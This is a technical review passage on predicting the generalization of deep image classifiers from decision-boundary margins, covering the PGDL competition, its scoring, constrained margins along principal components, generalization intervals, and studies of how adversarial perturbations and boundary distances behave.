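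A regression fitted to networks from one family might fail on any other. The networks in each collection are very similar. Jiang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks with each combination of settings, so if the split is random, about nine in ten held-out networks would have a counterpart with the same settings in the fitted set. They trained three residual networks with each combination, so nearly all of the held-out ones would have a counterpart.

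They also fitted one regression to all 756 networks, and its adjusted and cross-validated R² were both still 0.93. So one set of coefficients works for both architectures and both datasets. Individual comparisons across architectures are consistent with this. For example, a residual network with 91.7% test accuracy had larger margins, especially at the hidden layers, than a convolutional network with 87.2%. But the joint fit included every kind of network in the collection, so it didn't test whether the regression can predict gaps for a new architecture or dataset.

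A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. Jiang and colleagues produced some of the small gaps with weight decay so strong that the networks did badly even on their training images. A network that gets 13% of its training images and 12% of its test images right has a gap of only 1 point. When they included the misclassified training images as negative distances, they could predict test accuracy much better than they could predict the gap for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, with an adjusted R² of 0.98 against 0.71. The share of negative distances is the training error, which probably helps a lot with predicting test accuracy.

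More seriously, a hyperparameter could affect margins and generalization separately. Suppose weight decay enlarges the margins and also reduces the generalization gap through an unrelated mechanism. Margins would then predict the gap across networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, even if enlarging the margins did not itself improve generalization.

Suppose four networks are trained with weight decay and four without. Every network with weight decay has larger margins and a smaller generalization gap than every network without it, but within each group, margins are unrelated to the gap. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 contain one network from each group, and ranking by margin orders all 16 correctly. Each group contains six more pairs, of which three are ordered correctly. The total is 22 correct and 6 incorrect, which gives a Kendall's rank correlation of 16/28, or 0.57. The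 margins only distinguish networks trained with weight decay from those trained without it, yet this correlation makes them look like a useful predictor of the gap.

### The PGDL competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) designed the PGDL competition, described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, partly to guard against this kind of mistake. Participants wrote code that takes a trained network and its training images and returns one number, which should be larger for networks with a larger gap. The code didn't get test images or the optimizer's settings. There were 550 networks in eight groups, called tasks.

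| Task | Networks | Images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | CIFAR-10 | 67% to 86% |
| 2 | 54 | SVHN (house numbers) | 70% to 95% |
| 4 | 96 | CINIC-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 54% to 68% |
| 5 | 64 | CINIC-10 | 25% to 67% |
| 6 | 96 | Oxford Flowers | 58% to 74% |
| 7 | 48 | Oxford Pets | 45% to 52% |
| 8 | 64 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90% to 94% |
| 9 | 32 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 84% to 93% |

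Participants could download Tasks 1 and 2 (there is no Task 3) and see their scores on Tasks 4 and 5 while they worked, but the winner was decided only by scores on Tasks 6 to 9.

All the networks are at least 99% accurate on their training images, so a small gap can't be the result of poor training. Ranking the networks by gap is therefore practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy. The range of networks and images is still narrow. Every network is convolutional, with at most a dozen or so layers, and no image is larger than 32 × 32 pixels. Neither PGDL nor DEMOGEN contains a transformer.

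### The score

PGDL ranks entries by conditional mutual information. For every pair of networks, one variable indicates which network has the larger generalization gap, and another indicates which has the larger value of the measure. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Dividing it by the initial uncertainty gives a score from 0 to 1, which researchers usually multiply by 100.

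If each pair counts in both orders, and the measure agrees with the gap on a share p of the pairs, this works out as

score = 100 × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)).

The score is 0 when half the pairs agree, 3 when 60% agree, 19 when 75% agree, and 53 when 90% agree. A score that looks low can therefore reflect a fairly good ranking. In the example with eight networks, 22 of 28 pairs agree, which gives a score of 25.

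To make the score "conditional", Jiang, Foret and colleagues sort the networks into groups that share values of certain hyperparameters, such as learning rate and depth. With two learning rates and two depths, there are four groups. They compare only networks in the same group and average over the groups. In the example, grouping by weight decay gives the two groups of four, where half the pairs agree, so the score falls from 25 to 0. They repeat this for different choices of hyperparameters, in practice two at a time, and take the lowest score.

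The score is the same for p and 1 − p, so a measure that puts 75% of the pairs in the wrong order scores 19, just like one that puts 75% in the right order. Mouton therefore also reports Kendall's correlation, whose sign gives the direction.

The organizers intended the score to indicate whether a measure is causally informative about generalization. Confounding distorts it less easily than it distorts a plain correlation. But the score holds only a few hyperparameters fixed at a time, so some other property of the networks could still affect both their margins and their generalization gaps.

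### The margin entries

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, entered two margin measures. They had no regression to combine statistics from different layers, so they averaged each network's normalized hidden margins into a single number. They also measured margins around altered training examples rather than the originals. They argue that two networks can have boundaries equally far from the training images even when one boundary is much closer to slightly different images.

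The augmented margin uses training images that have been zoomed in on, mirrored and changed in contrast, and the mixup margin uses blends of two training examples. On Task 2, the plain hidden margin scored 40.0, the augmented margin 44.6 and the mixup margin 47.3. On Task 1, they scored only 1.9, 5.7 and 1.1, respectively.

These margins seem to carry information beyond how well a network handles augmented images. The networks' loss on the same augmented images scored only 1.5 on Task 1 and 6.6 on Task 2. A baseline that divides the product of the layers' spectral norms by the output margin scored 1.5 and 5.1.

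The margin measures did much worse on Tasks 6 to 9, which decided the competition. The mixup margin averaged 31.6 on Tasks 1 to 5 but 13.9 on Tasks 6 to 9, and it scored 1.5 on Task 8. A measure that ordered 72% of pairs correctly in every group would score about 13.9.

Natekar and Sharma won the competition with a third entry, which multiplies the error rate on blends of images from the same class by a measure of how loosely each class's representations cluster. This product, which is not a margin, scored zero on Task 1 but averaged 22.9 on the final tasks.

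Other entries also dropped sharply. Mouton reports that the organizers' review, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021), attributes part of the problem to data augmentation, because alterations that work well for one dataset can be wrong for another and some networks had already been trained on augmented images.

### A normalization that takes account of clusters

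Dividing margins by the total variance of the representations ignores how the representations are arranged. Two tight clusters far apart can have the same total variance as a shapeless cloud, but the clusters are much easier to separate. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang et al., 2021) replaces total variance with k-variance, which can distinguish the two arrangements.

The k-variance is computed from pairs of random samples of k points each. Every point in one sample is matched with a point in the other so that a total based on the distances between matched points is as small as possible. The k-variance is based on the average of this minimum over many such draws. Suppose half the points lie at 0 and half at 10, so that their ordinary variance is 25. If both samples contain the same number of points at 0, every point can be matched with one at the same location, and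 the minimum is zero. Points at 0 have to be matched with points at 10 only when those numbers differ.

The idea comes from a margin bound. Chuang and colleagues use the distance between matched points in two random subsets of the training data instead of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Tightly clustered representations therefore lower the bound.

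They applied the normalization to output margins and to linearized distances at the first hidden layer. The table compares average PGDL scores. Its last row, for plain hidden margins with the usual normalization, is an average calculated from Mouton's results for each task.

| Measure | Tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Tasks 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup margin | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Augmented margin | 30.1 | 9.3 |
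| Competition winner (not a margin) | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Output margin with k-variance | 21.5 | 6.5 |
| First-layer margin with k-variance | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| First-layer margin with total variance | 25.0 | 8.3 |

For first-layer margins, k-variance normalization does slightly better on the development tasks and slightly worse on the final ones, so the added complexity doesn't seem to help much. The comparison is not exact, because Chuang and colleagues use the median margin and Mouton uses the mean. Mouton also notes that researchers who worked with PGDL after its public release don't appear to have held out the final tasks while developing their measures. Their scores may therefore be too optimistic.

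### Repeating the regression on PGDL

In 2024, Mouton applied the regression method of Jiang and colleagues to each PGDL task, fitting it to two thirds of the networks and predicting the test accuracy of the rest.

With all 20 statistics, the average R² for Task 9 was about −2,215. The task has only 32 networks, and the regression fitted its 21 constants to about 21 of them, so it could match those perfectly and still predict the others very badly. When Mouton then kept only two statistics per layer, the upper quartile and the upper fence, the R² rose to 0.80.

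With only the hidden layers and two statistics per layer, R² was above 0.9 for Tasks 1, 2 and 4, close to the values Jiang and colleagues reported. It was between 0.6 and 0.75 for Tasks 5, 6 and 9, but only 0.38 for Task 7 and 0.30 for Task 8. Mouton suspects that those two tasks are hard because their networks are so similar, with test accuracies that span only 7 and 3 percentage points. Adding the input layer made little difference overall, and the input layer alone did much worse than the hidden layers for most tasks.

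### Which layer to measure

Without a regression, someone has to choose which layers to use. Mouton tried several choices, and for each one ranked the networks by mean normalized margin and compared the ranking with test accuracy. The table gives Kendall's correlation for each choice.

| Task | First hidden layer | Last hidden layer | Average of all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
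| 2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The first hidden layer is the best choice on average, but for Task 1 it is clearly worse than the last, and for Task 8 its correlation is slightly negative. One would need the test accuracies to know which layer to use for a given task. The depth of the last layer also varies within a task. In Task 1 it is the second convolutional layer of some networks and the sixth of others.

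The PGDL score can also differ widely between layers with similar correlations. In Task 2, the first and last layers have almost the same correlation, but the first layer scores 37.1 and the last scores 6.9. Much of the last layer's correlation must therefore come from hyperparameter differences between the networks, as in the weight decay example.

Tasks 4 and 5 show how much the type of network can matter. Their networks have the same design and the same choice of settings, except that those in Task 4 use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. For first-layer margins, the correlation is 0.80 with batch normalization and 0.54 without it. The lower figure is more surprising because test accuracies vary more in Task 5, which should make its networks easier to rank. However, this compares only two collections of networks.

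Task 4 also helps explain why a regression can look so much better than a simple ranking. With statistics from three evenly spaced hidden layers, the regression reaches an R² of 0.91, while averaging the mean margins of the same layers gives a correlation of only 0.18. The regression can give each layer a different weight, including a negative one, but it has to learn these weights from networks whose test accuracy is already known. The high R² values in the work of Jiang and colleagues are therefore evidence that margin distributions contain information about generalization, but much weaker evidence that networks with larger margins generalize better.

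The weak rankings probably have more to do with what is measured, and where, than with errors in the linearized distance, since Mouton's more accurate distances hardly improved the rankings.

### Changing only the starting weights

Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution of Classification Margins*, handled common causes differently. They trained 100 networks to tell cars from birds on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, keeping the architecture and settings the same and varying only the spread of the random starting weights.

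For each network, they divided the output margins by the product of the layers' norms, sorted them from smallest to largest, and took the area under the resulting curve. Before any cutoff is applied, this area is the sum of the normalized margins. Every network had the same number of training images, so ranking networks by this sum is the same as ranking them by average normalized margin.

The theoretical motivation is a standard margin bound. For two networks with the same architecture and training loss, the bound differs only in the product of the norms, so even a loose bound can suggest which network will generalize better.

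Banburski and colleagues sorted the 100 networks into ten groups of ten and found that groups with a larger area had a lower average test error. Networks with many training points close to the smallest margin tended to have a higher error. Averages over ten networks hide the variation between individual networks, so these results don't show how often the network with the larger area would be the better of two.

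The design also does not rule out that the spread of the starting weights affected both the margins and the test error. Networks that started with larger weights had smaller normalized margins and higher test errors. Testing whether margins add predictive information would require comparing networks that started with the same spread.

The timing of the measurement may matter too. Some theory predicts that with batch normalization and weight decay, all training points eventually reach the same output margin, and Banburski and colleagues saw the distribution flatten during training when they used both. If all the margins in each network were equal, the quartiles and fences would be equal too, and the networks' distributions would differ only in the size of the margin.

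## Measuring input distance only in selected directions

In the 2023 rankings by Mouton and colleagues, the correlation between input margin and test accuracy averaged only 0.24, even though the input margin should be the easiest margin to compare across networks. All the networks in a PGDL task take the same images, so the distances need no normalization and there is no layer to choose. The correlation was 0.68 for Task 2 and 0.63 for Task 4, but nearly zero for Task 1 and negative for Tasks 6 and 8, where networks with larger margins tended to be slightly less accurate.

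Those figures come from the linearized distance, and better estimates didn't help. With a variant of DeepFool, the average correlation fell to 0.09. Mouton later got 0.19 after tightening the rule for stopping the search on two of the tasks. Mouton and colleagues suspect that the direction of the shortest route to the boundary is usually unrelated to generalization.

### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

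Realistic images take up a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers often assume that these images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. In MNIST, for example, some border pixels are black in every training image. The training data does not penalize a network for changing its scores when those pixels change, so the decision boundary may be very close to an image in those directions. This does not lower test accuracy, because the same pixels are black in the test images.

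Mouton and colleagues took this explanation from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. To test it on a manifold they knew exactly, Stutz and colleagues created the FONTS dataset, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A known function, the decoder, produces each image from a short list of settings, which serve as coordinates on the manifold. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), Stutz and colleagues trained a generative network for each class as an approximate decoder.

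They could then attack a classifier in two ways. The regular attack changes each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack changes the coordinates by up to 0.3 and decodes them into an image. This change might rotate a letter or make it bolder, but the result is still an image the dataset could contain, with the same true label.

For each regular adversarial example, they searched for the closest image on the manifold. On FONTS, the closest image was almost always the original, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold more crudely from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

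Next they trained small convolutional networks on 250 to 40,000 images, to get networks with the same architecture but different test errors. On FONTS and EMNIST, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often against networks with lower test error. This relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less realistic. The success rate of the regular attack hardly depended on test error, except in networks trained on adversarial examples.

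The on-manifold result is nearly true by definition. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data source could produce and that the network gets wrong, so the attack amounts to searching for test errors. The result for the regular attack is more informative. More training data made the networks generalize better without making them noticeably more or less robust. But only the amount of data varied, and Stutz and colleagues say that other architectures and training methods can produce different combinations of accuracy and robustness.

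Training networks on on-manifold adversarial examples considerably reduced the test error on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST, as the approximation of the manifold got worse. Training on the most damaging shifts, rotations and other simple transformations restored the benefit without needing a generative network.

### The constrained margin

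Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs, so Mouton and colleagues use a flat substitute. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The constrained margin is the distance to the boundary when the search may move only along the first m of these directions, the top principal components p₁ to pₘ. Each has length 1, so every point in the search has the form

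x + β₁p₁ + … + βₘpₘ.

The formula follows from the linearized distance. Let a be the gradient difference between the true class and a rival, and let P be the matrix whose rows are p₁ to pₘ. A displacement δ = β₁p₁ + … + βₘpₘ changes the linearized score difference by

a·δ = β₁(a·p₁) + … + βₘ(a·pₘ) = (Pa)·β.

Because the components have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, δ is exactly as long as the list of coefficients β. This is the same minimization problem as before, with Pa in place of a, so

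constrained distance = |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ||P(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x))||₂.

The projection P can shorten the gradient difference but never lengthen it, so the constrained distance is at least as large as the plain one.

Suppose the score difference is 3 and the gradient difference is (1, 10). The plain distance is 3/√101, or about 0.30, and the shortest route runs almost entirely along the second axis. If the images vary mainly along the first axis and we allow movement only along it, the distance is 3/1 = 3.

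A second network with the same score difference and a gradient difference of (2, 1) has a plain distance of about 1.34 and a constrained distance of 1.5. It therefore has a larger plain margin than the first network but a smaller constrained margin.

A single linearization is less reliable over these longer distances, so Mouton and colleagues linearize repeatedly with their DeepFool variant, choosing each step within the subspace. Clipping pixel values to the valid range can then move the point slightly out of the subspace.

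To choose the number of components, they plot how much variance each one explains and use an algorithm to find the bend in the curve. This gives three to eight components, compared with the 3,072 coordinates of a 32 × 32 colour image. They settled on this rule using only Tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5, and didn't adjust anything for individual tasks. They don't use the class labels to choose the directions.

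### Results on PGDL

The table gives Kendall's correlation between mean margin and test accuracy.

| Task | Components | Plain input margin | Constrained, linearized once | Constrained, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 8 | −0.14 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
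| 8 | 4 | −0.12 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average | – | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The averages for hidden margins are 0.51 at the first hidden layer and 0.42 over all hidden layers. The iterated constrained margin beats the first-layer margin on every task except 4 and 5, and it beats the all-layer average on all eight.

More accurate distances help here, although they did not help the plain margin. Iterating raises the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.66 and the average PGDL score from 17.6 to 28.2. Keeping pixels within their valid range also helps on Task 8, where the correlation is otherwise only 0.47.

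On Tasks 6 to 9, the constrained margin has an average PGDL score of 27.03. Mouton and colleagues give 23.62 for the best earlier method in their comparison, by Schiff and colleagues, which measures how a network's accuracy changes as its training images are altered more and more strongly. (The task scores they list for that method actually average 24.18, the figure in Mouton's thesis.)

The constrained margin's lead comes entirely from Task 9, which has only 32 networks. It scores 51.5 there, and the rival scores 33.2. On the other three tasks, the constrained margin averages 18.9 and the rival 21.2. Mouton and colleagues also left out a method that tests each network on artificial images from a generative network, because that method doesn't link generalization to any property of the classifier. So it isn't clear that the constrained margin predicts better than the best methods that don't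 use margins. Its advantage over other margins is much clearer. The mixup margin, for instance, averages 13.9 on the same four tasks.

### Do the directions matter?

Mouton tested whether restricting the distance to any few directions would improve the predictions. For Tasks 1 and 6, he measured the distance within different sets of ten components: the first ten, then components 100 to 109, and so on. The first ten gave by far the best predictions. The correlation dropped sharply for later sets, and in Task 1 it became negative.

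Ten components picked at random also did much worse than the first ten. As Mouton added more of the other components to the top ones, the correlation fell towards that of the plain input margin. These results support the idea that directions of high variance are the useful ones, at least in these two tasks.

Sets from beyond about the thousandth component say little, because the search then has trouble finding any boundary point with valid pixel values.

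The constraint also changes how the boundary points look. Mouton picked ten random training images each from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and for each dataset used the PGDL network that generalized best. Without the constraint, the nearest boundary point looked identical to the original image. With it, parts of the CIFAR-10 images turned black or changed colour, and some of the Fashion-MNIST clothes gained faint sleeves as the predicted class changed to "pullover" or "shirt".

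### Where adversarial perturbations point

Mouton then examined which principal components the unconstrained perturbations move along. The analysis covered the best, median and worst network from each of Tasks 1, 2, 4 and 9, with 10,000 images per network. Mouton split each perturbation into its movements along each component, took their absolute values, and divided them by the largest so that every image had a similar weight. Adding these up over all the images gave each component's share of the total movement.

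| Group of components | Share of the variance in the images | Share of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | about 1% or less |
| Middle | 29% | most of the rest |
| Lowest | 1% | generally 40% to 80% |

One would expect the top group's share to be small because it contains few components. The components with the largest individual shares are in the middle group, which is more informative. The lowest components each contribute little, but there are very many of them.

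The shares come from sums of absolute movements, which give more weight to many small movements than Euclidean length does. Suppose a perturbation moves 1 unit along one component and 0.01 units along each of a thousand others. The thousand small movements make up 91% of the sum but 9% of the squared length. So the lowest components would probably have a smaller share if Mouton had used squared lengths.

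Networks in the same task mostly had similar patterns, apart from some of the least accurate ones. This may help explain why a perturbation that fools one network often fools another.

This result fits poorly with the theorems on clustered data, which show that a short perturbation along the sum of the cluster centres changes the network's answer. The cluster centres in such data lie in the directions of greatest variance, but the perturbations that change the answers of real image classifiers largely avoid those directions. The results are compatible because the theorems don't show that this perturbation is the shortest one that works. Still, feature averaging may not be the main reason image classifiers have such small input margins.

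### Where the constrained margin fails

Task 5 is the only task in which constraining the search made the predictions worse. Mouton's best correlation for it was 0.40, using 270 components, whereas the other development tasks did best with two to five. The reason is unknown. Task 5's networks lack the batch normalization used in Task 4, but Mouton couldn't check whether batch normalization has the same effect in other tasks because the competition's organizers had merged its parameters into the network weights.

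Network depth also affects the relationship between constrained margin and test accuracy. In Task 1, networks with two convolutional layers follow a different trend from those with six. The same separation appears, often less strongly, in Tasks 2, 4, 6 and 9. A given constrained margin can therefore correspond to different accuracies in shallow and deep networks, even though the ranking over the whole task is good.

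For other settings, the correlation is low in some tasks but not in others. Among networks that differ only in weight decay, for example, it is 1.00 in Task 9, 0.46 in Task 1 and −0.13 in Task 4.

The method assumes that the directions of high variance are the ones that matter for classification. Mouton gives an example where this is false. The first coordinate of each input is 1 or −1, depending on its class, and the other coordinates are random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is always right, and every input is about 1 unit from its boundary. But the top principal component consists almost entirely of noise, and moving along it hardly changes the first coordinate, so the constrained margin is enormous. A classifier with a slightly worse boundary would have an equally large constrained margin. Mouton argues that natural images don't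 usually behave like this, since the method works well on most of them.

The principal components also only roughly approximate the manifold. They give the same few directions for every image, whereas the directions along a curved manifold change from point to point. Mouton would like to try a better approximation but says it is unclear how to combine one with the linearized distance or DeepFool. The evidence is also limited to PGDL's small images and convolutional networks.

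A large constrained margin doesn't make a network robust. In the example with the gradient difference (1, 10), the boundary is 3 units away along the first axis but only 0.30 away in the most damaging direction, and an attacker can choose that direction. The PGDL results suggest that networks that generalize well tend to have boundaries farther from the images in input space, but only in the few directions in which the images differ most from each other.

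### Generalization intervals

Another approach measures the distance in many directions and keeps all the results. *Neural Expansion* (2026), a preprint, defines the generalization interval of a correctly classified input as the distance one can move from it in a given direction before the predicted class changes. The input margin is the shortest of these intervals over all directions. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the constrained margin is the shortest interval over directions in the chosen subspace.

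The preprint uses directions that depend on the network instead of principal components. It takes them from the Jacobian of the last hidden representation rather than of the scores. The singular value decomposition of this Jacobian splits the input space into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on. A small step along vᵢ changes the representation by the singular value σᵢ times the length of the step. The network is most sensitive along v₁ and least sensitive along the last directions. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero.

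The preprint proves a lower bound on the interval in each of these directions:

interval along vᵢ ≥ (q − δ) / (√c × ||W|| × σᵢ).

Here q is the output margin, c is the number of classes, ||W|| is the spectral norm of the last layer's weight matrix, and δ is an upper bound on the error of a linear approximation to the network. With q = 3, δ = 1, c = 10 and ||W|| = 1, the interval is at least 0.13 if σᵢ = 5 and at least 12.6 if σᵢ = 0.05.

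The bound is of limited use because δ has to cover the error along the whole line up to the boundary, and a deep network may be far from linear over a long line. If δ exceeds q, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

The bound along vᵢ follows from a more general theorem for any direction, which divides q − δ by the rate at which the scores change in that direction. Another theorem shows that the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input is at most √2 × ||W|| × σ₁. The last theorem restates the guarantee that an input margin gives, then uses the bound with σ₁ to put a lower bound on that margin.

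In a network trained on MNIST, the intervals averaged about 7 after one epoch and were similar in all singular directions. After 50 epochs the average was about 11.5, but the intervals had become shorter in the most sensitive directions. So the average over directions can grow while the input margin shrinks, because the margin depends on the worst direction.

*Neural Expansion* also reports that the gradient of the loss lies mostly in the sensitive directions. The first five of these directions often account for 80% to 95% of the gradient, but typically for only 20% to 40% of the difference between two images. This is consistent with Mouton's result that the most damaging directions are not the ones in which images differ most.

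### From training images to test images

The preprint uses the intervals to describe how networks classify new images. A training image "covers" a test image if the network predicts the same class everywhere on the straight line between them. In one MNIST network, about 47% of the training images in the predicted class covered a typical test image before training, and about 89% did after training. Only about 1% of the lines from training images of other classes reached the test image without a change in predicted class.

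Coverage is also high for misclassified test images, whose neighbours along these lines belong to the wrong class. Coverage therefore describes the shape of the regions into which a network divides the input space, but not whether the network classifies images correctly.

The preprint also measures distances perpendicular to the lines in two convolutional networks, to find out how wide the covered regions are. In 20 random directions at each of five points, the typical distance to the boundary was at least the length of the line. But searches for the input margin have shown that random directions are a poor guide to the shortest distance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the boundary could still be very close in other directions.

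In an MNIST network trained for ten epochs, interval growth had a correlation of 0.99 with test accuracy. The average interval between training images of the same class rose from 0.76 to 1.24 times the distance between them, while test accuracy rose from 86.2% to 91.7%.

A correlation within one training run is much weaker evidence than a correlation across networks. Many properties of a network change steadily as it trains, so any two of them are likely to be correlated. For example, if test accuracy after five successive epochs is 86%, 88%, 89%, 90% and 91%, its correlation with the epoch number is 0.99, even though the epoch number explains nothing about generalization.

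Training accuracy also usually rises during training, so the intervals might be related to how well the network fits its training images rather than how well it generalizes. In PGDL, every network has finished training and fits its training images almost perfectly, so neither progress through training nor training accuracy can explain much of the correlation.

### Changing the intervals during training

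The preprint gives two further arguments for a causal link. One is a proof, for two classes, that the error on new data can't rise if no interval shrinks. The proof assumes that once the network's prediction changes along a line, it never changes back.

An example from the preprint shows that the conclusion can fail without this assumption. All inputs lie between 0 and 3 and belong to class 1, and the only training point is at 0. One network predicts class 1 below 1 and above 2, so it is wrong on a third of the inputs. Another predicts class 1 only below 1, so it is wrong on two thirds. The interval at the training point is 1 for both networks.

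In real networks, a line sometimes leaves a class and returns to it. In the MNIST network with 89% coverage, most of the remaining 11% of lines must do this, because they start and end in the same predicted class but leave it in between. The exceptions are lines whose training image the network misclassifies.

The other argument comes from an experiment that added a penalty during training, applied to copies of the training images, each moved in a random direction by 8% of the image's length. In the "expand" version, the penalty encouraged the network to classify the moved copy correctly, and in the "restrict" version, to misclassify it confidently. The table shows the average over three runs of ten epochs each.

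| Network | Test accuracy: ordinary / expand / restrict | Average interval: ordinary / expand / restrict |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 87.4% / 89.0% / 75.2% | 1.87 / 1.94 / 1.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 85.3% / 86.4% / 77.9% | 2.01 / 2.04 / 1.49 |

Accuracy and intervals moved together in both networks, and differences in training length can't explain this, because the networks were compared after the same number of epochs. But the experiment doesn't show that the intervals caused the change in accuracy. The expand penalty amounts to training on noisy copies of the images, a form of data augmentation that could improve accuracy in other ways. The gains are also small, and the networks were far from their best, since 87% is a low accuracy for MNIST.

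The restrict penalty has a bigger effect, but it rewards the network for misclassifying images close to the training images. In the MNIST experiment, training accuracy was 73.9%, slightly below the test accuracy of 75.2%. The penalty made the network fit its training data less well but didn't create a generalization gap.

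## Boundary distances measured around individual images

Researchers who rank hundreds of networks summarize each one with a single number, usually an average distance to the decision boundary. Others have studied a few networks in detail to find out how many directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary, and why the boundary is closer to some images than to others.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

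An input margin is the distance from an image to the decision boundary in the direction where the boundary is closest. If the boundary were close in that direction only, a random disturbance would almost never reach it. Paiton and colleagues therefore looked for many directions in which the boundary is close, around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For both ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, they compared an ordinarily trained network with one trained on adversarial examples.

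A greedy search uses an optimizer to look for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction while keeping every pixel within its valid range. It then looks for the shortest one perpendicular to all the previous ones, and repeats this until it has 50. If the boundary were a single flat surface and the optimizer had found its nearest point, no direction perpendicular to that one would reach it. The later directions therefore contain information about how the boundary bends around the image and the boundaries with other classes.

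Paiton and colleagues list the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after steps of fixed length. The table below gives the share of the 100 images that each network still classifies correctly, as implied by those accuracies. Each cell lists the ordinary network first and the adversarially trained one second. Step lengths are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Length of step | 1st direction | 2nd direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
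|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% / 95% | 66% / 100% | 83% / 100% | 88% / 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% / 88% | 5% / 98% | 8% / 100% | 11% / 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% / 72% | 0% / 93% | 0% / 96% | 0% / 96% |
| 1 | 0% / 40% | 0% / 60% | 0% / 72% | 0% / 81% |
| 2 | 0% / 3% | 0% / 6% | 0% / 15% | 0% / 19% |

In the ordinary network, the median distance to the boundary is a little over 0.1 in the nearest direction and below 0.25 in the tenth direction. A step of 0.1, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, changes each value by about half of one brightness level out of 255. In the adversarially trained network, the median distance in the nearest direction is between 0.5 and 1.

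The boundary is also close in directions that combine these perturbations. Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the perturbations and searched along each one for the boundary. As they added dimensions, the average distance to the boundary grew less than proportionally, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. For one image they checked, the distance averaged 0.093 over random directions in the 50-dimensional space. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions around an image and are not isolated points.

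The averages are probably somewhat too low because they leave out directions in which the boundary lies beyond the valid pixel range. In some cases, only about 40% of directions remained for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Fifty dimensions are also a small fraction of 3,072.

Architecture made little difference to the distances in the ordinary networks. Among the adversarially trained ones, the WideResNet had somewhat larger distances than the ResNet-50, but this gap was much smaller than the one between the two training methods. The ordinary ResNet-50 is more accurate than the adversarially trained one (95.25% to 90.83%), even though its boundary is several times closer. But we can't infer from only four CIFAR-10 networks how distance and accuracy are related among networks trained in the same way.

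On MNIST the distances are larger, but adversarial training has a similar effect. A step of length 2 in the direction where the boundary was nearest changed the ordinary network's answer on about 98% of the images, compared with 30% for the adversarially trained network. Five training runs of each MNIST network gave similar results.

A perturbation's length is an imperfect measure of how much it changes an image. One perturbation of length 1.12 made a ship look a little like a car, but a horse was still clearly a horse after one of length 1.2.

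### How the distance changes during training

One might expect training to push the boundary away from the images. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by running DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after each epoch. (They included misclassified images, measuring the distance at which the network's wrong answer changes.)

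For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the images lay very close to the boundary before training. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then fell over the rest of the 40 epochs, steeply at first and more slowly later. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the decline was smaller. The average distances for training and test images were about the same throughout.

Overfitting doesn't explain the decline, because test error was falling during much of it. Mickisch and colleagues also reject the idea that the networks were too small to have both high accuracy and large distances. When they replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial examples, the same architecture kept most of its early distance on Fashion-MNIST, and on MNIST the distance increased slightly. This argument is weaker than the first, because ruling out a conflict between accuracy and distance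 would require an adversarially trained network with the same accuracy.

Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they kept getting closer during training, possibly because the training loss penalizes mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards them. Once the boundary passes one of these images, the image counts as correctly classified, and its tiny margin lowers that group's average. But Mickisch and colleagues found that this effect didn't fully explain why the correctly classified images were also getting closer to the boundary.

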